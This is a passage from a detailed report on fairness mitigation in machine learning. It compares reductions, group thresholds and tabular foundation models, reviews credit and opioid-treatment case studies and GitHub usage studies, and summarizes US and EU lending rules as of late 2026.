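The argument can fail if the base model's scores are poor. Suppose a learner can use only one of two features, and half the people in each of two equally large groups have a positive outcome. The first feature predicts the outcome correctly for 90% of group A but only 50% of group B. The second is right for 65% of both groups, with the same error rates for positive and negative outcomes. Ordinary training picks the first feature, which is right 70% of the time overall. To equalize the error rates, postprocessing has to make group A's predictions as uninformative as group B's, which lowers accuracy to 50%. A reduction can switch to the second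 feature and reach 65% accuracy.

The formal counterexamples that Woodworth and colleagues published in 2017 also involve particular loss functions and limited types of predictor. Cruz and Hardt found no such case among their 11,000 models. They say this is probably because boosted trees produce scores close to the true probabilities on tabular data (data in rows and columns). They did not test images or text, and they note that scores may be less accurate on small data sets.

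### When group membership is unavailable

Lenders don't always know an applicant's group, and in some settings the law restricts using it. The argument from perfect scores fails when a rule can't use the group, because the rule then has to treat people with the same features alike.

In that situation, the lender needs more information than the probability of repayment. Two applicants may be equally likely to repay, but one may have features that are more common in group B. Selecting that applicant does more to close a gap in selection rates. Unlike a single threshold on the repayment score, a reduction can use this difference, because its weights make the base classifier favor features associated with the group that has the lower rate.

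Cruz and Hardt's result therefore doesn't show that reductions are unnecessary when group membership is unavailable. The 2018 experiments don't show how well reductions perform in that case either, because every method tested had access to the sensitive feature.

### Running time and memory

On Cruz and Hardt's income and health insurance tasks, ExponentiatedGradient with boosted trees took about ten times as long to train as boosted trees alone. Across all their data sets, the two reductions took between ten and a hundred times as long. FairGBM added relatively little time, and training with the preprocessing methods took the same order of magnitude of time as ordinary training. Postprocessing added the least time. Its linear program usually took a few seconds, and calculating scores took most of the extra time.

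Reductions also need more memory, because they keep many trained models. Cruz and Hardt gave each reduction run 64 gigabytes and the others at least 16. The median run took 10 minutes on one processor, but the average was 112 minutes because a few methods, including ExponentiatedGradient, were much slower. The whole study used 20,526 processor hours, or about two weeks on a 64-core machine.

The increase in training time matters less when the base classifier is quick to train, as it was in the tests of Generalised Exponentiated Gradient. With boosted trees on a million records, a tenfold increase can lengthen training from minutes to hours.

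The methods differ more in computing time when a user wants the whole frontier between accuracy and disparity instead of a single model. ExponentiatedGradient needs a separate run for each tolerance, and the rounds within a run must happen in order because each depends on the last. GridSearch provides many points from one grid, and its models can be trained in parallel because they are independent. Postprocessing produces the entire frontier from one trained model.

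### Tabular foundation models and the loss of ranking quality

Tabular foundation models, a newer alternative to boosted trees, are neural networks pretrained on a large number of tables. They classify new cases using labeled examples included in their input, with no further training, so there is no training step in which a reduction could reweight the examples.

In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) built fairness into the initial training instead. They trained their model, FairTFM, on 300,000 synthetic tables, designating one column in each as the sensitive feature. They trained one part of the network to predict that feature and the rest to make the prediction fail. FairTFM needs the sensitive feature for the labeled examples but not for the new cases.

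One study compared FairTFM with ExponentiatedGradient wrapped around logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost for predicting income in Alabama. The results differed by sensitive feature. For gender, FairTFM matched or beat the reductions on equalized odds and true positive rate parity. It was also competitive for race, where every method left larger gaps. For age, the reductions had the better trade-off on equalized odds and true positive rate parity. These results come from one task in one state, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

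Kenfack and colleagues also tested XGBoost on 12 tasks from other data sets, including Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, and reported AUC as well as accuracy. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen person with a positive outcome higher than a randomly chosen person with a negative one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The table shows averages over the 12 tasks. For each reduction, it uses the tolerance that gave the smallest gap on the relevant criterion.

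| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Gap in selection rates | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 78.0% | 0.803 | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| Reduction, demographic parity | 77.7% | 0.695 | 0.062 | 0.075 |
| Reduction, equalized odds | 77.8% | 0.702 | 0.084 | 0.083 |
| FairTFM, mild setting | 75.2% | 0.803 | 0.049 | 0.056 |
| FairTFM, strict setting | 70.8% | 0.737 | 0.011 | 0.015 |

The reductions kept almost all of XGBoost's accuracy but lost about 0.10 in AUC. Most of that loss probably comes from the form of the output, because ExponentiatedGradient averages yes-or-no predictions and so gives many people exactly the same score. A single yes-or-no classifier has an AUC of

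(1 + TPR − FPR) / 2

which is 0.70 for a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 20%, however well the underlying scores ranked people. The AUC was also about 0.70 at every tolerance, even 0.90, at which the constraint should have almost no effect.

The loss matters if staff use the scores to rank applicants or if the number of places changes from month to month, but not if the institution only needs yes-or-no decisions. GridSearch avoids the problem if its base classifier produces graded scores. The low AUC is consistent with Cruz and Hardt's finding that the scores of constrained models performed well after unprocessing, because unprocessing needs a good cutoff for each group, whereas AUC depends on the order of everyone in the data.

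The tolerance also had surprisingly little effect on disparity. With the demographic parity constraint, the gap in selection rates was 0.068 at a tolerance of 0.01 and 0.066 at 0.90, where it should have been close to the unconstrained gap of 0.100. This is possibly because the experiment varied Fairlearn's `eps` and left `difference_bound` at its default. If so, the comparison covers only roughly one point on the reduction's frontier.

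Even if the table is taken at face value, FairTFM has smaller gaps but the reductions have higher accuracy, so neither method is better on both. Kenfack and colleagues did not test postprocessing with group thresholds, so their results don't change the conclusion from Cruz and Hardt's study. FairTFM's clearest advantage is convenience, since one trained copy handled every task, while the reduction results took 33 configurations, each trained three times on each of 12 tasks.

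### Language models as classifiers

General-purpose language models can also classify tabular data if someone rewrites each record as text. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight traditional mitigation methods with eight that rely on a language model. None of the 16 methods was a reduction. The language-model methods mostly worked by choosing which 16 labeled examples to put in the prompt, for instance by balancing groups and outcomes.

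On six tasks from three data sets, the traditional methods had on average 11.1% higher accuracy than the language models and between 48% and 60% less disparity, depending on the measure. The main language model was GPT-4o-mini. On the Adult data, the conclusion was the same with four stronger models, including GPT-5, but all of them are older than the current generation. Training a language model on all the records narrowed the difference but didn't give it a clear advantage.

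Earlier studies had reported better results for language models. Li and colleagues traced much of the discrepancy to those studies' test sets, which had equal numbers from each group and outcome. When they switched from such a set to one with the natural proportions, the average gap in selection rates more than doubled. A frontier measured on an artificially balanced test set may therefore be misleading for any method.

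Their results also show that postprocessing methods differ greatly in quality. On COMPAS, with sex as the sensitive feature, one method that changes output labels to equalize error rates lowered accuracy from 64.6% to 60.9%. Another, which changes only predictions near the decision boundary, left accuracy almost unchanged at 64.7% and cut the gap in selection rates from 0.284 to 0.057. On Adult, the second method was the less accurate of the two, lowering accuracy from 84.9% to 77.6%. Neither is the procedure that Cruz and Hardt tested, so a poor result for either is little evidence against well-chosen group thresholds.

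### Leveling down

A frontier shows total errors and the gap between groups, but not which group's outcomes changed. The gap can shrink through leveling down, which makes the better-off group worse off without helping the other. In the clearest cases, every group ends up worse off.

For the lender who counted a default as twice as costly as turning away a good borrower, a 10-point limit on the difference in approval rates reduced the rate from 80% to 16% in group A and from 30% to 6% in group B. The constraint limits only the difference, so lowering group A's rate satisfies it just as well as raising group B's.

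Whether a group does worse can also depend on the measure. With equal costs, the same limit raised both groups' approval rates, to 96% and 86%. Group A's error rate fell from 24% to 20.8%, but group B's rose from 40% to 48% because more of its members received loans they couldn't repay.

Earlier researchers had found leveling down in image and language tasks. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for it in tabular data. They tested eight mitigation methods, none of them reductions, on 44 tasks built from five data sets and four kinds of model. They ran each combination 20 times.

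They found a trade-off between groups instead. Of the 44 tasks, 32 had a single sensitive feature, which gave 256 combinations of task and method. The better-off group's selection rate fell significantly in 52% of these combinations and rose in 7%. The worse-off group's rate rose in 64% and fell in 3%. True and false positive rates followed the same pattern, as did most results for the 12 tasks with two sensitive features.

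Of the eight methods, reweighting was the most similar to a reduction. On average, it lowered the better-off group's selection rate from 48.9% to 44.6% and raised the other group's from 34.8% to 38.5%. Agarwal and colleagues noted that a grid search for equalized odds can produce the same weights, so a reduction might well behave similarly, but Chen and colleagues did not test one. Li and colleagues' comparison can't confirm this either, because it reports accuracy and disparities but not each group's rates.

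The difference from image tasks may come from overfitting. Large image models can reach almost zero training error under the constraint and then do worse for everyone on new data. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the average training error was 9%, and each group's rates changed by similar amounts on training and test data. Applying a reduction to a learner that memorizes its training data could produce results closer to those on image tasks.

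Chen and colleagues also tried applying MirrorFair, the strongest of their eight methods, only to the worse-off group. That group kept its gains, and accuracy did not change significantly in 28 of 32 tasks. The gap in selection rates was significantly larger than with the full method in 16 tasks, because the better-off group's rate was no longer lowered. The overall selection rate rose by an average of 3.3 points instead of 2.3, which could be a problem for an employer with a fixed number of jobs. Like group thresholds, this approach requires knowing each person's group at decision time.

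A user can check a reduction for leveling down by comparing each group's selection rate and error rates before and after mitigation. If the gap closed mainly because the better-off group's rate fell, changing the weights on false positives and false negatives in the objective may produce a different solution at the same tolerance. The user can also replace the parity constraint with bounded group loss.

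## How practitioners use Fairlearn and its reductions

The best-documented industry case is probably a 2020 study by Microsoft and the consulting firm EY, which looked at loan applications. A reduction nearly closed a gap in error rates between men and women at no measurable cost to the lender, and the finished model did not need an applicant's sex as an input. The study does not report that any lender used the model.

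### The credit study by Microsoft and EY

Dudík, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing and mitigating unfairness in credit models with the Fairlearn toolkit*, worked with more than 300,000 loan applications. Each had 121 inputs, which came from personal details, existing credit products, credit bureau files and real-estate information, and did not include sex. About 8% of the applicants defaulted, defined as falling more than 90 days behind on payments within a year. The team trained boosted trees on 70% of the applications, using the LightGBM library with default settings, and tested the model on the other 30%.

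In this study, a positive prediction means the model expects a default and the lender rejects the application, so a false positive is a rejected applicant who would have repaid, and a false negative is an approved applicant who defaults. In the loan example from the earlier sections, a positive prediction meant approval.

Dudík and colleagues assumed that a default costs the lender 11.5 times as much as turning away a good borrower. Good borrowers outnumber defaulters by the same factor (92% to 8% of applicants), so the lender's cost reduces to the average of the false positive and false negative rates. The team considered the ratio realistic but chose it partly because it gives such a simple measure, and no lender had calculated it from its own books.

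| Model | False positive rate, women and men | False negative rate, women and men | Larger gap | Average of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27% and 35% | 37% and 31% | 8 points | 32% |
| Group thresholds | 31% and 31% | 34% and 35% | 1 point | 32% |
| GridSearch | 32% and 33% | 32% and 33% | 1 point | 32% |

The original model rejected more of the men who would have repaid and approved more of the women who went on to default. Moving its single cutoff could narrow the gap between men and women to 4 points, but this raised the average error to 40%. Every cutoff with an average error below 34% left a gap of at least 6 points.

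Separate thresholds for men and women, set with Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, worked about as well as GridSearch with an equalized odds constraint. The remaining 1-point gaps have a margin of error of about 2 points. The deciding factor was legal. Group thresholds require the applicant's sex for every decision, which Dudík and colleagues describe as illegal under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US law against discrimination in lending. The rules under that act include a narrow exception for thresholds that differ by age, but none for sex. GridSearch needs applicants' sex only in training.

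The team notes that training a model with information about sex might itself be legally problematic, and that lawyers were still debating the point. Some of the model's other inputs, such as those related to age and marital status, would also need legal review.

The study reports no results for ExponentiatedGradient. GridSearch makes no random decisions, so it suits a lender that must give reasons for every automatic rejection, though Dudík and colleagues don't say they chose it for this reason. They reported the model from the grid with the smallest gap. They describe a training set and a test set but no separate set for choosing among models, so if they chose using the test set, the 1-point gap slightly understates the disparity.

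The averages also don't show that the gap in false positive rates closed mostly because the rate for women rose, from 27% to 32%, while the rate for men fell by only 2 points. If women default at the overall rate of 8%, then among 1,000 women who apply, the new model rejects about 46 more who would have repaid and about 4 more who would have defaulted. The lender breaks even if a default costs it 11.5 times as much as rejecting someone who would have repaid.

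It is harder to say whether the women benefit. A default can ruin a person's credit score or lead to bankruptcy, so some of the 4 women who would have defaulted may be much better off without the loan, but the other 46 lose a loan they could have repaid. Dudík and colleagues concede that their fairness measure treats gaps in the two kinds of error symmetrically, and that they assumed each kind of error costs both groups the same. They suggest modeling costs in more detail next.

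The study ends by describing two other models from the grid as "possible candidates for deployment". At a bank, such a model would still have to pass independent validation and get management's approval.

### Fairlearn's public version

EY's loan data are not public, so Fairlearn's *Credit Loan Decisions* repeats the exercise on 2005 records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. The example adds a partly artificial input, "Interest", to create a disparity between men and women. By design, this input predicts default better than any other.

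In the Taiwanese example, both error rates are higher for women than for men. A larger share of the women who would have repaid are rejected, and a larger share of the women who will default get a loan. In the EY data, by contrast, the original model erred in opposite directions for men and women.

The example also uses ExponentiatedGradient instead of GridSearch, running it at tolerances of 0.01 and 0.02 to produce 36 models in total. It then selects one of these models instead of using the randomized classifier. Fairlearn gives two reasons: regulation or technical limits may rule out random decisions, and a mixture of many models is hard to interpret. The selected model has the smallest gap among those whose average error is at most 1.5 points above the original model's.

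On the test data, that model has a false positive rate of 22.7% for women and 14.5% for men, and false negative rates of 24.8% and 16.1%. Its gaps are about 8 and 9 points, even though it comes from the run with a tolerance of 0.01, because the tolerance applies to the mixture, not to each model in it. Anyone who follows the example and reports the tolerance as the model's disparity will greatly understate that disparity.

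Group thresholds reduced the gaps to 0.3 and 3.6 points in the same example. They also raised the average error from 19.8% to 23.8%, so neither method matched the EY study, where disparities fell with almost no loss of performance. Because the disparity in the example is artificial, these figures are weak evidence about lending. The example is more useful as a template for an analysis, except that it uses the same test records to choose the model and to report the results. A real project should choose the model on separate records.

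### Predicting who stays in opioid treatment

A recent health study shows in more detail how a reduction can affect each group. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) used US records of 366,825 outpatient treatment episodes that ended between 2015 and 2019. All the patients were receiving medication for opioid use disorder, such as methadone or buprenorphine. The team predicted whether a patient would drop out early (54% did) and whether a patient would stay longer than 180 days (39% did). A clinic with limited staff could use such predictions to decide who gets reminders, counseling or help with transport.

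Boosted trees were the most accurate learner. Before any mitigation, they wrongly flagged 57% of the Black patients who did not drop out, compared with 30% of the White patients who did not. Removing race from the inputs narrowed the difference but left false positive rates of 47% for Black patients and 32% for White patients, so other inputs were acting as proxies for race.

Wang and colleagues compared reweighing (a fixed set of training weights), exponentiated gradient and group thresholds, using software from Fairlearn or AIF360. The table gives their results for boosted trees with race as the sensitive feature, averaged over ten runs.

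| Outcome and method | Accuracy | False positive rate, White and Black | True positive rate, White and Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, no mitigation | 62.6% | 30% and 57% | 56% and 79% |
| Dropout, reweighing | 62.5% | 34% and 37% | 60% and 61% |
| Dropout, exponentiated gradient | 63.4% | 50% and 54% | 75% and 76% |
| Dropout, group thresholds | 62.4% | 37% and 38% | 62% and 62% |
| Staying, no mitigation | 65.9% | 12% and 27% | 29% and 53% |
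| Staying, reweighing | 65.8% | 13% and 18% | 32% and 40% |
| Staying, exponentiated gradient | 65.7% | 14% and 14% | 33% and 33% |
| Staying, group thresholds | 62.6% | 37% and 38% | 62% and 63% |

Judged by accuracy and the size of the gaps, the reduction did well on both outcomes. It reached those gaps in opposite ways, though.

For dropout, it brought White patients up to roughly the level of Black patients. Given the group sizes, the share of White patients flagged as likely dropouts rose from 44% to 63%, while the share of Black patients flagged fell only from 70% to 67%. Overall, the model flagged 64% of patients instead of 48%. It found many more of the White patients who were about to drop out, but a clinic that can offer extra support to half its patients could no longer help everyone the model flagged.

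The fairness constraint is probably not the main cause of that rise. Exponentiated gradient produced almost the same jump when Wang and colleagues used ethnicity or age as the sensitive feature. It was also more accurate than the unconstrained model, which is odd because a constraint by itself can only rule out possible models. More likely, the reduction minimized the plain error rate, which favors predicting dropout when 54% of patients drop out, while the unconstrained model used a cutoff that flagged fewer patients. If so, the comparison mixes the effect of the constraint with the effect of a different objective. A clinic could bring the share of flagged patients back down by weighting false positives more heavily in the reduction's objective.

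The reduction narrowed the gap between Black and White patients mostly by predicting that fewer Black patients would stay in treatment. Before mitigation, the model correctly identified 53% of the Black patients who stayed longer than 180 days; afterward, it identified 33%. The share of all Black patients predicted to stay fell from 38% to 23%, while the share of White patients rose from 18% to 21%. The effect on Black patients depends on how a clinic uses the predictions, although the fairness metrics are the same in either case. Black patients lose if the clinic reserves places in a long-term program for patients it expects to stay, and gain if it focuses its effort on patients it expects to leave.

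None of these models predicts well. Always guessing that a patient will not stay 180 days is right 61% of the time, and the best accuracy in the lower half of the table is less than 5 percentage points higher. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor predictions to records that lack details such as social support and how reliably patients take their medication.

The team did not use exponentiated gradient with their neural network, saying that such networks don't handle sample weights stably. That reason is doubtful, because they did apply reweighing to the same network, and reweighing also relies on sample weights. The analysis is retrospective, and the team says they did not test how the methods would perform in a working clinic.

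### What public code shows

Code repositories give a broader view of practice than case studies, which come from people who chose to write about their work, though repositories have biases too. In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for projects that use any of 13 Python fairness packages, including Fairlearn and AIF360. Of 1,885 candidates, they kept the 204 whose code calls one of the packages.

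About 71% of the 204 are for learning and exploration, such as tutorials and toy services. The other 60 address a practical problem, such as credit approval, fraud detection or keeping patients in care. Among these 60, 44.8% of mitigation took place during training, 37.9% before it and 17.2% after it.

These percentages are less precise than they look. Das and colleagues do not state the total, but 13, 11 and 5 out of 29 would give exactly these figures. A separate table in the same paper gives counts that add up to 25, 16 and 8 (51%, 33% and 16%). Both sets of figures give the same order, which also matches the order in the research literature, so the repositories may just reflect which methods researchers have published and packaged.

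Reductions presumably belong to the category that Das and colleagues call "fairness constraints", which made up 20.7% of the mitigation. That would be 6 uses on the first count and 11 on the other. The category also includes other methods that build constraints into training, so the public evidence on how people use reductions for practical problems may come from a handful of projects.

The search covered ordinary Python files but not Jupyter notebooks, where many data scientists do their analysis. It also missed repositories without recent activity, because GitHub's search does not return them. Das and colleagues excluded practical projects with a single contributor as well, because they regarded these as private.

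A bigger difficulty is that a project on a practical subject may never have been used in practice. One of the 60 projects examines the use of force by London's Metropolitan Police, and another estimates how long patients will stay in hospital, but it does not follow that a police force or a hospital acted on the predictions. Similarly, a call to a mitigation function does not show whether the mitigated model beat the original or ended up in the final product. Institutions such as banks usually do not put their production code on GitHub, so the repositories are better evidence of what developers try than of what institutions use.

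In *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects*, Mim, Zohra and colleagues (2025) collected 62 open-source fairness tools, mainly through keyword searches on GitHub. Only 32% of the tools had been updated within the past year, and all of these were for Python or R. They put the share of tools that offer both measurement and mitigation at 50%, with the mitigation mostly during training. The collection ranges from full toolkits like AIF360 to an ethics checklist, and the study doesn't report how many people download each tool.

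### Measuring is more common than mitigating

Developers can use Fairlearn without running a reduction, since much of the package measures disparities. Measurement also appears to be the more common use of fairness software in general, judging by the GitHub data. Das and colleagues found that 50 of the 60 practical projects relied on basic quantities, such as the number of false positives, which a developer can use to compare groups. The other 10 used ready-made group metrics. None measured fairness for individuals or for finer subgroups.

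Fewer projects went on to mitigate disparities. Of those that did, Das and colleagues report that 68.2% made predictions, 22.7% supported the operation of models and 9% analyzed data or models. These percentages are consistent with a total of 22 projects, which would mean that a little over a third of the 60 tried to reduce a disparity, by any method. The study's examples of projects that bring in a fairness package after evaluating a model include PyCaret, a general-purpose open-source machine learning library that uses Fairlearn.

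This matches what Fairlearn's own developers had found in industry. Besides running a mitigation algorithm, a team that finds a disparity can collect more data on one group, change what the model predicts, or give up the project. Fairlearn's download counts and GitHub stars are therefore weak evidence of how often practitioners use its reductions.

There is even less evidence about reductions in production. The Microsoft and EY study ends with candidates for deployment, the opioid study analyzes old records, and the GitHub study covers function calls, not decisions about people. None of them follows a reduction after launch to find out whether the gap stayed closed, how staff treated the predictions or what happened to the people affected. Some organizations may still be using reductions without reporting it. Lenders rarely publish their models, and while the law on training with sex or race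 is unsettled, a lender that uses a reduction has some reason not to disclose it.

### How practitioners coped with the toolkits in 2022

Few projects get as far as mitigation, and the reasons partly involve the people who use the software. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, watched practitioners try Fairlearn and AIF360 on a realistic task. Earlier studies had asked practitioners for opinions and recollections, or shown them results the researchers had prepared.

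The participants worked in fields such as finance, retail, legal technology and the public sector. All had encountered fairness problems at work, but none had used a fairness toolkit. The study began with 41 volunteers, and 11 completed it. Before the interview, each of the 11 spent 30 to 60 minutes using about 650 records to build a model that predicted which students at Portuguese secondary schools needed tutoring. In the interview, they spent roughly equal time exploring both toolkits, chose one, and tried to assess and reduce the disparities in their own model while thinking aloud.

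The researchers picked the tutoring data because the right approach isn't obvious. For example, the records include the parents' education, which could serve as a sensitive feature, since a model might neglect children from less educated families, or as useful information about who needs help. Fairlearn and AIF360 can calculate a gap for any groups a user names, but the user has to decide which groups matter and which errors do harm.

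Deng and colleagues found that participants wanted more help with exactly this step, relating a metric to the setting in which people will use the model. They also wanted help in explaining a complicated fairness analysis to colleagues without technical training. In choosing and judging a toolkit they had four needs:

- learning about fairness and the current state of research from the toolkit itself
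- getting started quickly, because their jobs left little time for it
- fitting the toolkit into the machine learning software they already used
- finding code for the newest algorithms, or for algorithms made for their own field

Some participants fell into known pitfalls or misused the toolkits. Deng and colleagues blame this largely on how little time organizations allow for fairness work. The first two needs conflict here, because someone with only an afternoon can get a mitigation algorithm running long before learning what its constraint means.

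An anonymous online survey supplemented the interviews. Of the 71 people who started it, 56 finished at least one section and 21 finished all of it, so the number of answers varies by question. Both samples are small, and the interviews show first encounters with the software rather than experienced use. Fairlearn has also changed since 2022.

Some later evidence suggests that the same difficulties persist. Das and colleagues used a statistical method to group 4,212 issue reports and comments by topic. The texts came from the GitHub pages of 11 fairness packages, more than half of them from Fairlearn's. A third concerned the use of data sets, a fifth asked for opinions, and 12% were about methods for preparing features, including a question on how to use several sensitive features together. Only about 1% dealt with troubleshooting. They conclude that users struggle to work out what fairness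 means in a given context, and that the mix of problems has hardly changed in several years.

That fits what Deng and colleagues observed, but it is an imperfect test. Maintainers also use issue trackers to talk to each other, and some of the requests for opinions are about how to run the project or whether to depend on another package. People who quickly gave up on a toolkit are also unlikely to have posted there.

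## How to choose among mitigation methods

Before comparing methods, a team needs to know where the disparity comes from, because the cause may be something no mitigation algorithm can change.

### Whether to constrain the model at all

When the data are the problem, more records or more informative features can lower one group's errors without raising another's. In the loan example, a feature that distinguished repayers from defaulters in the South would help group B most, since 70 of its 100 members live there.

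The target variable can also be wrong. A hospital that uses predicted spending for the next year as a proxy for illness will underestimate how ill patients are if they rarely see a doctor. Equalizing selection rates hides part of that error, while predicting a direct measure of health addresses its cause. In other cases the prediction is adequate, but the decision based on it causes the harm. A lender can ask borderline applicants for more documents or offer them a smaller loan instead of rejecting them.

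The case for equalizing error rates is that one group should not bear more of a model's errors than another. If a model rejects a larger share of creditworthy women than of creditworthy men, more of those women are denied loans they would have repaid. A constraint can narrow that gap even when nobody has found its cause, and it gives the lender a number to check later.

The argument against equal rates is that they can require different standards for people with similar risks, or loans that hurt the borrowers. When the lender in the example goes from approving only applicants in the North to approving everyone, group B gets 70 more loans, 40 of which default, and group A gets 20 more, 8 of which default.

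Some people also think fairness means that borrowers with equal risk should get equal terms. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology lender, found that the lender's risk estimates were not calibrated within groups, meaning they did not match actual default rates. Adding race and gender to the risk model fixed this and would have removed the pricing gaps between equally creditworthy groups, but US law forbids such a model, according to the audit. A reduction can't be used instead, because calibration can't be written as one of its constraints.

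Lenders' own compliance teams sometimes use a similar standard. One lender interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) described a model as low-risk if its predicted default rate for each group matched that group's historical rate. This test is weak because a model could pass while assigning every woman the same average risk, which would make it useless for distinguishing women who are likely to default from those who aren't.

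A fairness constraint makes the most sense when the labels are trustworthy, the same error does similar harm in every group, and the team has already looked for better data and a better prediction target.

### When the team can know group membership

The choice next depends on whether the team has the sensitive feature, and at what stage. If the feature is available and lawful to use for every decision, the natural first choice is to take the most accurate model and set a separate threshold for each group, since this method did at least as well as every other in Cruz and Hardt's comparison. Fairlearn's version is ThresholdOptimizer.

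CorrelationRemover also needs the sensitive feature for every decision, even though it works on the data before training. It subtracts from each input the part that a linear regression on the sensitive feature predicts. Suppose a data set has equal numbers of men and women, with average incomes of $60,000 for men and $50,000 for women. The method subtracts $5,000 from each man's income and adds $5,000 to each woman's. A man and a woman who both earn $55,000 then enter the model at $50,000 and $60,000.

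ExponentiatedGradient, GridSearch and adversarial training need the sensitive feature only during training, as long as it isn't one of the model's inputs. In adversarial training, one neural network predicts the outcome while a competing network tries to guess the sensitive feature from that prediction. FairTFM uses the same kind of competition.

If nobody recorded the sensitive feature, all five methods need an estimate of it. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) describes how, in enforcement cases, the US consumer finance regulator has estimated race from surnames and addresses. Errors in such estimates depend on where people live, as does much of the other data in a credit file, so the simple correction for randomly mislabeled groups may fail.

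### Training with the feature and setting thresholds by group

US discrimination law distinguishes between *disparate treatment*, where people are treated differently because of a protected characteristic, and *disparate impact*, where a neutral policy hurts one group more without adequate justification. Using a different threshold for each group is a clear form of disparate treatment. If a lender's cutoff is 0.60 for women and 0.65 for men, a woman who scores 0.62 gets the loan but a man with the same score doesn't.

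A reduction that leaves sex out of the inputs gives those two applicants the same answer, or at least the same chance of approval. Sex influenced which formula the lender adopted, but the formula doesn't use the applicant's sex.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argue in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that this difference is smaller than it looks. When other features correlate with the group, a model trained this way treats the groups differently through those features. It can also discriminate within a group. In the loan data, once the surcharge for approving group A passes 1.32, the majority rule approves only the South. It then rejects the 30 members of group B who live in the North because they share that region with group A, although 20 of them repaid, a higher rate than among group B's members in the South.

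Lipton and colleagues also show that such methods generally give a worse trade-off between accuracy and parity than using group membership openly. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) adds evidence from neural networks trained for demographic parity. The networks did not receive the sensitive feature at decision time, but their last layer still separated people by group. The paper tested preprocessing and a penalty added during training, not a reduction, but large multipliers in a reduction also push the base classifier toward separating people by group.

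These arguments concern substance, and a court might care more about form. The formal difference is the main reason to accept a reduction's additional drawbacks in lending, as in the Microsoft and EY study, but a lender shouldn't treat it as a settled defense.

### US lending rules in late 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the act through Regulation B, which recognized disparate impact for decades. In a final rule from April, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the bureau reversed this position and concluded that the act does not authorize disparate-impact liability.

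The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, and binds lenders unless a court sets it aside. Four organizations, including the National Fair Housing Alliance, sued in May but did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case is pending, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog. Written arguments in that case run until January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed a second suit in October, as Rouzer reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

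The change removes one legal reason to use a reduction. In a disparate-impact case, a lender can defend a policy as a business necessity, but the plaintiff can answer that the lender refused a less discriminatory alternative. Reductions are a systematic way to look for such alternatives. While the rule stands, the federal credit act no longer gives lenders this incentive for car loans and credit cards. The act still bans disparate treatment, and a court may apply that ban to training that uses sex or race.

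Mortgages are different because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB acknowledges that ruling and the Court's recognition of such claims in employment.

Regulation B also limits who can run a reduction. Kumar and colleagues explain that it generally bars lenders from asking applicants about race, color, religion, national origin or sex. Mortgage lenders are the main exception, because another law requires many of them to collect and report race and sex. Other lenders may ask in order to test their own compliance, if they tell applicants that answering is voluntary, but few ask. The testing exception covers data designed and used for testing, so a lender would need legal advice before training a model on that data. The April rule did not amend these provisions.

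It did narrow *special purpose credit programs*, through which a lender could openly reserve credit for people who share a characteristic such as race or sex. For-profit lenders face new prohibitions and conditions on these programs, so they have less freedom to consider group membership when making credit decisions.

### EU rules on sensitive data and credit

EU data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data. The annotated text of the European Union's *Article 4a* lists these categories, which include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. A lender therefore needs only an ordinary legal basis to train a reduction with applicants' sex, but a special one to train it with their ethnic origin.

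The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, widened that special basis. The old provision covered only providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that develop them. The new Article 4a also covers organizations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems. They may process special categories of personal data only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the Commission had proposed the lower standard of "necessity", which Parliament and the Council both raised.

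Several conditions on data use affect the choice of method. The team must show that it could not correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymized data. It must restrict and document access to the data and not share it with other parties. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

A reduction fits these conditions fairly well because it uses the sensitive feature only for a limited time. Group thresholds need it for every new applicant as long as the model is in use, which is hard to reconcile with strict necessity and deletion if a training method would work. Deletion is a problem for reductions too, because the team can't check a later version of the model against data it no longer has.

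The article permits but does not require bias correction by users of high-risk systems and by everyone involved with other AI systems. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to look for and correct bias in their data. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include systems for credit scoring of individuals, now start on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026.

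Consumer credit in the European Union is also subject to *Directive 2023/2225* (2023), which has applied since November 20, 2026. Under Article 18(3), lenders may not use special categories of data to assess a consumer's creditworthiness. This appears to rule out separate thresholds by ethnic origin but to leave open the use of such data in training under Article 4a. *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 6* (2023) also forbids credit conditions that discriminate on grounds listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include sex. It allows different conditions only where objective criteria justify them.

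### Rankings, random decisions and small groups

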